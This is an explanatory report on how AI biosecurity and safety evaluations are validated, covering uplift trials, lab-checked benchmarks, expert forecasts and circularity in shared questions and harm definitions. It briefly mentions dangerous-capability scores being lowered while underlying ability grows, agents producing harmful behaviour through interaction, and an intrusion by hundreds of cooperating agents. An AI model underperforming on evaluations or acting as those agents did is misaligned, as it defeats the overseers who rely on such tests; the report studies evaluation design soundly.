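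Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. Assessors did not know which group had produced each sample. The models ran without the safety classifiers that would normally filter some requests, so filtering cannot explain the low success rate.

Only 4 of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 in the control group, who had the internet but no models. With so few successes, the interval for the model group's success rate runs from a quarter of the control group's rate to more than two and a half times that rate. The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in cell culture, where 68.8 per cent succeeded compared with 55.3 per cent of the control group, but even that difference was not quite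 statistically significant (P = 0.059).

Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which uses the results on each task to improve the estimates for the others. They estimated that access to language models multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62), and that the probability of any benefit was 85.5 per cent. This is useful evidence of a modest effect, but it is weaker than a planned result because they decided on the analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded.

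The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. The model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In cell culture, the model group succeeded about six days sooner on average. The models therefore seem to have helped people get further, even though hardly anyone in either group finished the core sequence.

### Why the results differ

The age of the models cannot explain much of the difference, because both studies used nearly the same models. Their age does limit what either study shows about current models, because VCT scores have risen considerably since then and nobody has published a trial of similar size with models from 2026.

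Low statistical power explains part of it. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. The actual rates were much lower, so the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. The main result is therefore weak evidence that models do not help, but stronger evidence against a very large effect. The upper end of the trial's interval is well below a fivefold increase, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of an effect that a safety study should be able to detect.

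Physical skill probably mattered, but the distinction between laboratory and computer work oversimplifies its role. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. However, more than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor.

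Part of the problem in DNA assembly was that the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups asked for the right materials about equally often. The researchers had chosen the models partly for their results on written questions about DNA assembly, so good answers to those questions did not guarantee good advice for this task.

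How people used the models also mattered. Four in ten people in the model group never uploaded an image. However, those who used the models more did not do better at cell culture. As the trial went on, the model group came to find the models less helpful, while the internet group increasingly believed that models would have helped. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Four hours of training before the trial may have done little to change that.

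The choice of tasks probably widened the gap between the studies. People with only the internet were almost certain to score badly on the VCT because of its search filter, and a low baseline makes a large uplift ratio easier to reach. The laboratory trial had no such filter, and many people succeeded at cell culture with only the internet. The fourfold figure therefore measures help with problems that searching rarely solves, which may be only some of the problems a novice faces.

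The core sequence also required success at every task. If a model removes only one of two obstacles, the other will still stop most people. A useful model could then have little effect on the final success rate until it, or a later model, also helped with the second obstacle. Slow progress in trials could therefore be followed by a sudden rise.

Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, warn against directly comparing uplift estimates from such different studies. They recommend measuring several kinds of help separately, including finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovering from failure. They also expect people with some university training in biology to benefit more than complete novices in some cases, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. A small effect for novices would not rule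 out a larger one for these users.

Given the two studies, it is hard to defend treating a high VCT score as evidence that a novice could complete the laboratory work. The studies better support the narrower interpretation that a high-scoring model can help novices answer difficult written questions. But neither study shows whether models with higher VCT scores help more, because participants could switch between models. To find out, researchers would have to assign people to different models and compare the results.

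### Checking a benchmark's answers in the laboratory

Trials with people are expensive, so some benchmark makers check only whether the answers their benchmark marks as correct work when physically tested, not whether a novice succeeds.

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on three tasks that combine biology with programming. In one, models wrote instructions for a laboratory robot that mixes liquids to join pieces of DNA. The benchmark runs the instructions in simulation and checks, for example, whether the quantities and materials are right. A simulation can miss physical problems, so instructions that pass may still fail to join the DNA in a laboratory.

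To check this, the researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini-high write instructions for a real robot. A person sent the model photographs of the equipment, told it where the materials were, and passed on any error messages. The model worked out the quantities itself and rewrote the instructions until they ran. Sequencing confirmed that all three attempts produced the expected DNA.

This is direct evidence that a model's instructions can work outside a simulation. But three successes are too few to establish how often they will work, because a method that succeeds only 37 per cent of the time would succeed three times in a row about one time in twenty. The experiment also used a commercial kit with its maker's instructions, which was probably easier than carrying out a new procedure.

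The physical experiment provides even less evidence about whether the benchmark's scores are valid for comparing models. It involved one model, which is not among the eight in the published results, and the researchers did not run instructions that had scored badly. If low-scoring instructions also worked, the benchmark would be too strict. Liu and colleagues saw a higher success rate in the laboratory than in simulation. They think this is because models did not always check their work in the simulator, whereas in the laboratory a person returned every error message. The score may therefore underestimate what a model can do when a person reports every error to it.

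A better check would select instructions from several models across the whole range of scores and run them all on the robot. This would show how often high-scoring and low-scoring instructions produced correct DNA, and whether partial scores meant anything. The procedure can use harmless DNA, so the main obstacle would be cost.

Liu and colleagues also compared models with biologists who could program. On the robot task, nine of these experts averaged 0.20 out of 1, while the models averaged between 0.51 and 1.00. The laboratory experiment does not validate that comparison. The experts made programming mistakes, and for some of the benchmark's tasks they would normally use design software instead of writing code. Their scores may therefore reflect the coding format more than their ability to do laboratory work.

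### Scoring against measurements that already exist

*DRYLAB-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), published in October, scores models against the results of earlier experiments, which avoids new laboratory work. Models propose small changes to proteins in 30 scenarios, without access to the experimental measurements. The benchmark has 187,695 measurements of how proteins with such changes behaved, so a computer can score most proposals without an expert or a judge model.

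Experiments measure different properties in different units, so the benchmark converts each result to a common scale:

standardised score = (measured value − average for that experiment) ÷ standard deviation

The makers oriented each scale so that a higher value means more of the property they consider risky. A score of 1 is one standard deviation above the average change in the same experiment, and scores are limited to between −3 and 3. The benchmark averages the scores of each model's three preferred proposals, weighted by the model's stated confidence in each. For example, proposals scoring 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5 with confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 would average 0.70, compared with 0.50 without weighting. The final figure therefore reflects both how good a model's proposals are and how well the model judges them.

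When the models had no extra tools, 21.4 per cent of their proposals were among the top tenth of measured changes, clearly better than the roughly 10 per cent expected from random choices. The benchmark's other headline figure, that 67.6 per cent of proposals beat the average, is harder to interpret because a few extreme values could shift the average, and random choices would then not necessarily beat it 50 per cent of the time.

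Scoring individual answers against measurements removes experts' opinions from that step, which is an improvement over using a disputed answer key. It can also reveal errors that a computer prediction would miss. In one scenario, the signal from a tool based on evolutionary patterns had a correlation of −0.815 with the experimental results, so ranking proposals by that signal would have put them almost in reverse order.

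But the benchmark still scores some proposals using computer predictions instead of measurements. When models could use tools over several rounds, about 84 per cent of their proposals had a matching measurement. This share differs between scenarios and models, so a fair comparison should also report results for the measured proposals alone. The measurements are also public, so a model could have seen some of them in training. The benchmark's makers analyse memorisation separately, but a new set of unpublished measurements would be a stronger check.

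The experiments also measure one property of one protein at a time. A change that affects this property might have other effects that make an organism less able to survive or spread. In some scenarios, the benchmark subtracts points for breaking a biological constraint such as stability, but this covers only part of the problem. The name "Biosecurity Risk Score" therefore overstates what the measurements support, and "skill at predicting laboratory measurements" would be closer to what has been validated.

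Hidden measurements can settle whether an answer is right, but they cannot show whether the benchmark covers the right scenarios, and choosing those also relied on judgement. The makers started from policy documents about biological risks, then kept only scenarios with good existing measurements. An important danger could therefore be missing because nobody had measured it, or because measuring it would be unsafe.

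### SecureBio's ranking of evidence

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks evidence in four tiers. Theoretical arguments are at the bottom, followed by evaluations, real-world uplift studies and, at the top, incidents and near-misses. Demonstrations, such as a worrying conversation with a model, have no tier of their own because SecureBio sees them mainly as a way to present other evidence.

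SecureBio builds evaluations, so it has an interest in defending them, but its argument about cost is hard to dismiss. It estimates that developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars and running it on each new model costs much less, while a large enough uplift study costs millions. So far, it considers only Hong and colleagues' trial large enough. Researchers might repeat such a trial once a year, but companies release models much more often.

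The tiers describe what each kind of evidence can show when researchers collect it well. A good benchmark can be more informative than a bad trial, and SecureBio says that very small laboratory experiments are hardly better than anecdotes. A trial can also give false reassurance if it tests the wrong people or tasks. For example, if the main concern is a trained biologist from a neighbouring field, a trial with complete novices may miss the effect. Even an attack might not show how much difference AI had made.

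### Correlates of uplift

To reduce the cost of evaluation, SecureBio proposes finding "correlates of uplift", cheap tests whose results track those of trials. The idea comes from vaccine research, where scientists use easily measured signs of an immune response to estimate how well a vaccine protects people. If a benchmark tracked uplift closely enough, evaluators could run it on every new model and save trials for occasional checks.

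A team could begin with the conversations from a completed trial, find where participants got stuck, and check whether bad advice from the model was responsible. It could then give newer models benchmark tasks about the same problems. Hong and colleagues' trial would be an obvious place to start because the models often recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. The team could give a newer model the same goal and list of materials and see whether it chooses correctly. If it does, that obstacle has probably become smaller.

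That would still not show that a novice with the newer model would finish the task. A reader who commented on SecureBio's article pointed out that the argument holds only if the bad advice caused the failure, the newer model would have given better advice, and the participant would then have succeeded. The last assumption is especially uncertain, because a different answer early on would have changed the rest of the conversation, and the participant might have followed the better advice and then failed at the next step. The reader thought individual cases could still be useful, which seems right.

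Vaccaro and colleagues propose a more statistical approach. They would use a regression to predict uplift from several benchmark scores:

predicted uplift = constant + weight₁ × score₁ + weight₂ × score₂ + …

A formula for predicting uplift from benchmark scores would take its weights from past trials. A developer could enter a new model's scores and run another trial only if the predicted uplift passed a set threshold. The formula could use different benchmarks for biology and cyberattacks, since the relevant skills may differ.

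### What data the correlates would need

Each trial supplies very little data for a formula that predicts uplift from benchmark scores. A formula with three benchmarks and a constant has four numbers to estimate, so results from only four models would normally fit it perfectly even if the benchmarks had nothing to do with uplift. Researchers would need results from many more models, with a wide range of scores. They would also have to keep the participants and tasks similar, because a difference in uplift might otherwise come from an easier task or more experienced users.

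They would also need much more precise estimates. If two trials each produced an interval proportionally as wide as the one around Hong and colleagues' estimate of 1.42, one uplift ratio would have to be about 2.4 times the other for the difference to be statistically significant. Most differences between one model and its successor are probably smaller than that.

Comparing several models within one trial would help because everyone would do the same tasks under the same conditions. But the trial would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap the size of the one in cell culture, 55 against 69 per cent. With three models and an internet group, it would need around 800 people, more than five times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited. Recording progress step by step, as they did, could reduce that number because people who do not finish would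 also provide information.

Published results offer a small hint that the idea could work. Vaccaro and colleagues list Anthropic's uplift ratios for one virology task as 1.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5, so the more capable models appear to have helped more. But three models are too few to show which benchmark predicts uplift best, because almost any capability benchmark would rank them the same way.

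The estimates in the same list can also be unstable. Anthropic reported a ratio of 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 on planning how to acquire a biological weapon, then 1.5 for the same model on that kind of task in a later report. Differences in the participants, differences in the exact task and chance may all have contributed. Anyone fitting a formula to such results could easily mistake differences between trials for differences between models.

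### Objections to using a correlate

General capability could also explain a correlation between scores and uplift, so researchers should check whether the VCT predicts uplift better than a general benchmark does. They should make the prediction before the next trial, because a formula chosen afterwards can fit past results but fail on new ones.

A test score that correlates with uplift could stop doing so once companies began to rely on it, which is when the correlation would matter most. SecureBio notes that basing decisions on evaluations changes developers' incentives, and that a company could lower a model's score on a dangerous-capability test while the model's underlying ability continued to grow. Keeping some test questions private and repeating trials from time to time would make it easier to detect when scores no longer tracked uplift.

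Sudden changes would be harder to anticipate. A model might improve steadily on a benchmark but become much more useful only once it could handle the last difficult step in a procedure. A formula based on earlier models would include no data from beyond that point. SecureBio acknowledges this problem and doubts that anyone can say in advance where such thresholds lie in biology.

Another reader of SecureBio's article questioned how much new trials would add after one model had shown clear uplift. If later models are at least as capable, the reader argued, the important question is whether their safeguards work. This makes sense for deciding whether to add protections, but a correlate would still be useful for deciding how strong those protections should be, or whether a company had removed enough hazardous knowledge to relax them.

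Another weakness of both trials and correlates is that they cannot use the dangerous task itself. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest rating harmless and dangerous tasks on features such as complexity and required expertise, then testing whether results on one task predict results on similar ones. Applying the findings to the dangerous task would still be an extrapolation. Their suggested standard is also fairly weak, because it would allow most of the variation in results to go unexplained. The main text gives the example of a harmless task that explains more than 25 per cent of the variation in results on similar tasks, while the appendix recommends a minimum correlation of 0.25, which corresponds to about 6 per cent.

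### Turning scores into forecasts of risk

Even a good estimate of uplift is not enough to estimate risk, which also depends on how many people would try to cause harm, whether they could get materials, and whether somebody would stop them. No trial can measure all of this, so some researchers ask experts to estimate it.

Two studies from 2025 connected such estimates to benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, tied estimates of biological risk to models' performance on the VCT. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on managing AI risks, used tasks from a cyber benchmark in its expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting experts' estimates. In both studies, the experts could consider a benchmark result, which is more definite than "a more capable model".

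A forecast of this kind usually covers both when a model will reach a given score and how much the risk will rise once it does. Anyone can check the first prediction by running the benchmark. The second is much harder to check, although cyberattacks are frequent enough to test at least some of the intermediate estimates.

Experts' accuracy in predicting when models will reach a score is weak evidence that they are right about the risk it indicates. Somebody may understand AI progress well but know little about why biological attacks fail, and a biosecurity specialist may have the opposite strengths. Experts could also be right about the risk even if models reach the score five years earlier than they expected, but governments would then have less time to act.

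The laboratory trial is a rare test of the second kind of prediction. In a companion study, experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate forecasts) predicted that 12 per cent of participants would complete the core sequence without models and 27 per cent would with them. In the trial, 6.6 per cent completed it without models and 5.2 per cent with them.

Chance could explain the error for the internet group. If the true success rate had been 12 per cent, a group of 76 people would have had five or fewer successes about 9 per cent of the time. But chance cannot plausibly explain the error for the model group. If the true rate had been 27 per cent, the probability of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been roughly one in a million. The forecasters therefore greatly overestimated what novices could do with models.

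The forecasters' estimate of the relative effect was less clearly wrong. They expected models to multiply the success rate by 2.25. The researchers' pooled estimate for the core sequence was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35 that just includes the forecasters' figure. The difference would still matter in a risk estimate. If a group had a 2 per cent chance of success without models, the forecasters' ratio would raise it to 4.5 per cent and the trial's to about 2.6 per cent.

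This is one set of forecasts about one trial, so it cannot show that experts generally exaggerate the danger. Hong and colleagues note that it fits a wider pattern in social science, where forecasters tend to overestimate the effects of the treatments being tested. The researchers' own planning assumptions were even further from the result, although they had run pilot tests. Estimates of a whole attack should probably be even less certain, because they involve more steps and there is much less evidence about each one.

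Experts also disagree, and a single average can conceal this. Vaccaro and colleagues cite a report by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, that found wide differences in how experts judged the biological risks of AI. Suppose five experts think a new model multiplies the risk by 1.1 and four think it multiplies it by 20. The median is 1.1, which suggests almost no added risk, and the mean is 9.5, but neither figure shows that the panel is split. As with disputed ratings of answers, reporting each expert's estimate and reasons would be more informative.

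The wording of the question can also affect the answer. When experts estimate the risk "if a model scores above 60 per cent on the VCT", they may imagine a future in which models have also improved at planning, searching and controlling laboratory equipment. Their estimate would then include the effects of those abilities, so evaluators would be wrong to attribute the whole increase in risk to the skill that the VCT measures. Asking experts to compare two otherwise similar models with different VCT scores would better isolate the effect of that skill.

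Researchers could also ask the same experts to predict the results of uplift trials before the trials begin. Accurate predictions would show some understanding of how a model's abilities affect what people can do, and would be a better reason to trust an expert's estimates than seniority or confidence. Experts who predict well might still be wrong about attackers' intentions and access to materials, which a trial with volunteers does not test.

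## How earlier judgements of harm enter a new test

A trial can show whether a score is related to an outcome, but somebody has to decide beforehand which outcomes to study. Every comparison in a validity argument depends on a similar decision. If two tests rely on the same earlier judgement about what is dangerous, they will tend to agree whether or not that judgement was right. Their agreement is therefore no evidence that the judgement is correct, and using one test to validate the other is at least partly circular.

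Earlier judgements of harm can enter a new test through copied questions, a borrowed list of harms, experts who share a view of the subject, or a judge model that marks answers by an older definition. FUSE, Jin and colleagues' evaluation of chemical and biological misuse, is a useful example because they traced where its questions came from.

### Where FUSE's questions came from

Of the 200 questions in FUSE's harm stage, 84 came from LabSafety Bench, a test of whether models recognise safety risks in scientific laboratories. Another 66 came from LAB-Bench's ProtocolQA and 50 from WMDP. The harm score is meant to measure how usable a dangerous answer is, but these benchmarks were designed for other purposes.

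Jin and colleagues also sorted the questions into 18 capability classes. Chemical safety accounts for 71 of the harm questions and general background biology for 64, so about two-thirds of the harm score comes from ordinary safety and science. Only three harm questions concern chemical warfare agents, compared with 62 of the 298 scenarios in the defence stage.

The source of the questions may partly explain why FUSE's judge model gave much higher marks than the experts did to answers the experts considered harmless. The marking guide rewards complete, practical answers, so good advice on laboratory safety can score highly even though it is harmless. Comparing the gap between the judge model's marks and the experts' marks for each question source would test this explanation.

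The 3,773 knowledge questions come from SciKnowEval (a collection of science questions), GPQA and a Chinese university entrance exam, and none come from WMDP. Most of them therefore test background science, although the models rank in nearly the same order on the 304 hazard questions alone (a rank correlation of 0.93).

The background questions have more effect on the level of the scores. Eleven of the 12 models did worse on the 304 hazard questions than on the whole set, by up to 7.3 points. On the 138 questions closest to practical misuse, Claude 3 Haiku did 16.8 points worse. A team that used the full score to estimate a model's knowledge of specific hazards would therefore usually overestimate it. The correlation of 0.93 is also weak evidence about biology, because 265 of the 304 questions are about chemistry.

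### How much agreement shared questions create

Suppose two teams each have a test of 200 questions, and 60 of the questions (30 per cent) appear in both. Even if the other 140 questions on each test are unrelated to one another and to the shared ones, the models' scores on the two tests will correlate at about 0.30.

This result depends on four assumptions. Each question counts equally, models' results vary by the same amount on every question, results on different questions are uncorrelated, and a model gets the same result on a shared question both times. If v is the variance of the results on one question, each test's total score has a variance of 200v. The two totals have only the 60 shared questions in common, so their covariance is 60v:

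correlation = 60v ÷ √(200v × 200v) = 0.30

If the tests have different lengths, n₁ and n₂, and share k questions, the formula becomes:

correlation = k ÷ √(n₁ × n₂)

FUSE's correlation of 0.93 is between the 304 hazard questions and a full set of 3,773 questions that includes them. According to the formula, this overlap alone would produce a correlation of 304 ÷ √(304 × 3,773), or about 0.28. Most of the agreement must therefore come from something else, probably general scientific ability. Comparing the 304 questions with the other 3,469 would remove the overlap.

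Copied questions are also a minor problem for comparisons between FUSE's harm score and WMDP. FUSE uses 50 of WMDP's 1,681 biology and chemistry questions, and this overlap would produce a correlation of only about 0.09. WMDP marks multiple-choice answers as right or wrong, while FUSE rates how harmful open answers are. A model can do well on one and badly on the other, so the true effect is probably even smaller.

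The assumption that different questions are uncorrelated matters most. If the 60 shared questions all test one skill and correlate at 0.2, while the rest remain uncorrelated, the correlation between the two tests rises from 0.30 to about 0.85. The shared questions then account for most of the variation in both totals, because a model that does well on one tends to do well on the others. If each test's own 140 questions also correlate with one another at 0.2, but not with the shared ones, the correlation between the tests falls to 0.16. We therefore cannot tell how much agreement the shared questions create from their number alone.

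In practice, models that do well on one set of questions usually do well on others too. Suppose that percentage scores on the shared questions and on each test's own questions have the same variance, and that any two of these sets of scores correlate at 0.5. Scores on the two tests' own questions would correlate at 0.50, but adding the shared questions to both would raise the correlation to 0.69. A team can avoid this increase by leaving the shared questions out of one of the two scores.

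A check for duplicate questions can miss that two tests drew on the same source. If two teams each picked 50 questions at random from WMDP's 1,681, they would share only one or two on average. The check would find almost nothing, even though both teams had accepted WMDP's decisions about which knowledge is hazardous.

### Borrowed lists of harms

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and classified each by how well people already understood the risks it covered. Of these, 170 (81 per cent) tested only for well-documented risks. Another 33 tested for new examples of risks that researchers already expected. Five covered problems that are familiar in other fields but that safety testers usually overlook, and two tested for harms that nobody had predicted.

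LLMArena put several AI agents together and found harmful behaviour that arose from their interaction. The Hugging Face intrusion, in which hundreds of agents shared what they had discovered, shows why exploratory tests like this are worth having.

The benchmarks also had similar formats. In 143, the model answered only one message, and 186 used a fixed set of questions. If a new test and its comparator both stop after one message, neither can detect a harm that develops over a long conversation, and even a strong correlation between their results would not reveal the omission. Only 72 of the benchmarks included a statement of the risks they left out.

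A team that reuses an existing severity scale may be relying on little more than someone's opinion. Yu and colleagues found that 36 benchmarks distinguished between levels of harm, but only 14 of them gave a principled reason for the distinctions, such as earlier research or an industry standard.

These figures cover safety benchmarks broadly, including tests of bias, toxicity and privacy. The search terms did not include "capability", so the review may have missed many dangerous-capability evaluations. The researchers also stopped adding benchmarks when new ones no longer revealed new patterns, so the percentages do not come from a random sample. The concentration on known risks is still large enough to be convincing, though it may be weaker or stronger among dangerous-capability evaluations.

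A list of harms drawn from laws and company rules depends less on one research team's judgement. AIR 2024 based its categories on eight government regulations and 16 corporate policies. It also has wider coverage than earlier benchmarks, and reports that the most comprehensive of the three it compared covered only 71 per cent of AIR 2024's detailed categories.

However, this approach can also be circular. Companies can train their models to follow company policies, and those models would then score well on a benchmark based on the same policies. High scores would show that the models follow the policies, but not that the policies cover the most serious dangers.

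An overall score also depends on how much weight each category gets. Claude 3 Sonnet refused 82.6 per cent of AIR 2024's requests for sexual content and 84.7 per cent of those involving violence or extremism, so the two categories look about equally safe. Yu and colleagues multiplied the failure rates by how often each kind of content appeared in a large collection of real conversations, and found that expected exposure was about nine times higher for sexual content. Weighting by severity instead of frequency could easily put violence and extremism first. Giving every category equal weight also makes a judgement about harm, even if unintentionally.

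### What the EU list shows about coverage

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists capabilities and behavioural tendencies that developers should consider when assessing systemic risk. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to match 194,955 benchmark questions to the 13 capabilities and nine tendencies on this list. They checked the model's decisions against a sample of 597 questions labelled by people.

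On average, 61.6 per cent of each benchmark's relevant questions concerned models' tendency to make up information, and 31.2 per cent concerned unreliable performance. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate itself or develop AI autonomously.

The search was less comprehensive than its total of nearly 195,000 questions makes it sound. The questions came from six benchmarks, none of them a dangerous-capability suite, and two of them, MMLU and BBQ, supplied 89 per cent of the questions. Prandi and colleagues left out coding and mathematics tests, which they considered less relevant. They also left out SecureBio's evaluations, although their own survey of company documents listed OpenAI and Anthropic as users of those evaluations.

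The result therefore shows only that some popular general benchmarks do not cover these dangers; other tests may. Even so, a team that builds a test of whether models can evade oversight cannot count a high correlation with MMLU as convergent evidence of the test's validity, because MMLU contains no questions about that ability.

This method can find gaps in the benchmarks but not in the EU list, because the language model checked only for what was on the list. A gap in a list can go unnoticed. FUSE's 18 classes, for example, did not include attacks on agriculture, so Jin and colleagues placed a scenario about one under "delivery and dissemination". A reader who saw only the class totals would not know that the test included a threat to farming, or that the group had only one such scenario.

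### Experts who share a view

Experts who have read the same papers, attended the same meetings and worked for the same organisations may make the same mistakes. Suppose each expert's danger ratings have a variance of 100, of which 40 comes from real differences in danger, 40 from a mistaken view that all the experts share, and 20 from individual errors. Any two experts' ratings will correlate at 0.80, because they have 80 of the 100 in common. But each expert's ratings will correlate with the real danger at only √0.40, or 0.63.

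Now suppose a second panel has no shared mistake, and real differences in danger account for 80 of the 100. Its members also agree at 0.80, but each member's ratings correlate with the real danger at √0.80, or 0.89. Agreement alone therefore cannot show which panel is more accurate.

Adding experts from the same circle helps only a little, because their individual errors cancel out but their shared mistake remains. Even for a very large panel from the first group, the correlation between the panel's average rating and the real danger could not exceed √(40 ÷ 80), or about 0.71.

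The problem gets worse if the same group also writes the questions, sets the threshold and estimates the risk. If its members assume that novices mainly lack good advice, they could write questions about advice, rate good advice as dangerous, and raise their risk forecasts as test scores rise. These results would look like separate pieces of supporting evidence, but they would all depend on the same assumption.

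Removing disputed items can make specialists appear to agree more than they do. If two specialists rate 200 answers and disagree about 40, they agree on 80 per cent. Dropping the 40 raises their agreement to 100 per cent, although neither has changed their mind. Sometimes an item should be removed because its wording is unclear. But if the specialists disagreed about whether an answer was dangerous, the team has removed the very items that called its definition of harm into question. Yu and colleagues warn that majority voting can also erase minority views.

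### Judge models with an earlier definition

A marking guide is often the most detailed definition of harm in an evaluation. FUSE's guide gives only a quarter of the harm marks for going beyond public information. The experts who checked the judge model used the same guide, so their comparison shows how similarly people and the judge apply the definition but doesn't test whether the definition is right.

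For instance, an answer with full marks on the other three aspects and none on this one would score 75 out of 100. If the user could have found all of it with a quick search, the uplift might be close to zero. The score would then be a poor measure of uplift, even if the judge and the experts agreed on it perfectly.

AIR 2024's judge model has the same limitation. Its marks agreed closely with people's (kappa of 0.86), but this supports how the judge applies the scale, not the choice of harms. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) note in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, that using language models to evaluate other language models can add uncertainty unless people's ratings or task results provide an independent check. Task results are a better check on a definition of harm than expert ratings, because experts who use the judge's marking guide have already accepted its definition.

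A small change in definition can rearrange a ranking. Jin and colleagues calculate expected harm by multiplying a model's average harm score by the share of questions it answers. Their main version counts an empty reply as safe, as FUSE usually does. On this definition, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 63.9, the third-lowest expected harm of the 12 models.

The alternative version uses the same models and answers but counts only visible refusals as safe, and assumes that each missing reply would have been as harmful as the model's other answers. Claude Opus 4.8's score then rises to 77.2, the highest, and GPT-5.5 has the lowest, at 66.3.

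### Whose views of harm are represented

Yu and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Ali and colleagues in which people rated the same model responses. Men found the responses less toxic than women did. Conservative participants rated the responses higher for emotional awareness than liberal participants did, and Black participants rated them higher on this than White participants did. An average score would therefore depend on who took part.

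These ratings concern toxicity and tone, so they do not show whether a public health official in Kenya and a virologist in the United States would disagree about a dangerous answer. The panels used in dangerous-capability research are often too small or too uniform to show how much country or profession affects a judgement of harm. Three specialists in chemical and biological safety checked FUSE's judge, ten security experts from one company estimated the costs for Google DeepMind's cyber evaluation, and SecureBio recruited some of its virologists at an American society's annual meeting.

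Translation can also make a test seem more international than it is. Jin and colleagues work in Beijing and gave the models their harm questions in Chinese, but 116 of the 200 questions came from WMDP and LAB-Bench, both led by American organisations. If FUSE agreed with an American benchmark, the result might look like agreement between experts in two countries, even though some of that agreement came from using American choices twice.

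Raters' backgrounds matter more for some judgements than for others. Nationality and politics should not affect a judgement of whether a laboratory step works, although a specialist used to different equipment may notice something that others miss. Whether an evaluation should give priority to attacks on people, crops or power stations depends more on what someone stands to lose. A country that relies heavily on farming might reasonably choose different priorities from one whose main worry is its electricity network.

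One CBRN evaluation recruited 46 technical and 32 operational experts, enough to compare the two groups' ratings. Publishing such comparisons would show whether people who understand the science and people who understand attacks see the same danger. A panel of 78 would be too small to compare many countries as well, since three raters from each of five professions in ten countries would require 150 people.

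### The case for keeping old definitions

Despite these problems, reusing definitions and questions is useful because it lets evaluators compare models. On the same set of FUSE chemistry questions, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 44.0 per cent correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 79.5 per cent. If Jin and colleagues had changed the questions and the definition of a hazard between the two models, nobody could tell how much of the difference came from the models.

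A team can replace some of a test's questions and still compare scores from the old and new versions. Jin and colleagues propose keeping a fixed group of questions, called anchor items, whenever they change the rest of the knowledge test. Models' results on the anchors would show how difficult the new questions were, so scores from both versions could go on one scale. So far they have tried this only with artificial data, because they have not yet replaced any of FUSE's questions. The method works only if the anchors' difficulty stays the same, and they would become easier if they leaked into training data.

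Reusing questions is also safer, because every new set of questions about weapons creates more hazardous material that somebody has to protect. An established set has usually had some expert review already, and a new team can spend its money on checking the answers.

Experts may also agree because they are right. Virologists who think a technique is difficult may all have tried it and failed. An outsider who has never used it could add an error instead of removing one. The second invented panel had no shared mistake, so discounting its agreement would have meant ignoring very good evidence.

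These are strong arguments for using old definitions to measure change over time, but weaker ones for using them to decide whether a model is dangerous, because a definition can stay the same for ten years and be wrong throughout. Old tests can also become too easy. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which had become poor at distinguishing between the best models. These included 54.5 per cent of the benchmarks over five years old and 42.9 per cent of those under two years old, so a new test may not stay useful for long either.

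Members of a panel may agree because they share knowledge or because they share a mistake. Checking their predictions against results can show which. In the laboratory trial described above, experts and forecasters greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed with language models, and further agreement among them would not have revealed the error. The better a panel predicts such results, the more reason there is to keep its definitions.

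### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is to record each question's source, its author's profession and country, the threat model the author had in mind and any later changes. Yu and colleagues classify it as a low-effort task to state whose values inform the judgements of harm. A team that could not publish hazardous questions could still publish how many came from each source and give trusted reviewers the full record.

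Jin and colleagues searched the 200 harm questions in FUSE for matching strings of eight characters and found that 38 were near copies of other questions, all of them from ProtocolQA. The set therefore contains only about 162 distinct questions, and uncertainty intervals that treat all 200 as separate are about 10 per cent too narrow. This search cannot find questions that express the same idea in different words. Jin and colleagues also did not check for duplicates within the 3,773 knowledge questions.

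Once a team knows where its questions came from, it can choose comparison tests with separate sources. At least one should have different authors, a different list of harms and a different scoring method. In biology, such a test may not exist, and writing one takes specialists' time and creates more hazardous material. Until one exists, the team can report its correlations with and without the shared questions, which takes almost no extra work.

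Recruiting experts who doubt the threat model is more expensive but could improve accuracy even as agreement falls. In the invented example, two experts from the same circle agreed at 0.80, but averaging the ratings of any number of experts from that circle could not raise the correlation with the real danger above 0.71. If the team replaced one of the two with an expert from another circle whose errors were just as large but unrelated, the pair would agree at only 0.40, but the average of their ratings would correlate with the real danger at about 0.76.

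A second expert helps only if they know as much about the subject as the first and make different mistakes. Someone who rates everything as harmless would not help. The team should involve knowledgeable sceptics before it writes the questions, and ask them which obstacles the threat model leaves out and what result would change their minds. If they only mark finished answers, their input comes too late, because the choice of questions already reflects the original view. The extra discussion would take time, which companies may not have shortly before a release.

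Publishing disagreement costs little money but makes decisions harder, because a regulator may want one score and one threshold. The disagreement need not delay a model's release if the model is below the threshold under every reasonable definition of harm. If the definitions put it on different sides of the threshold, the regulator has to decide which harm the rule is meant to prevent, and should state that decision openly.

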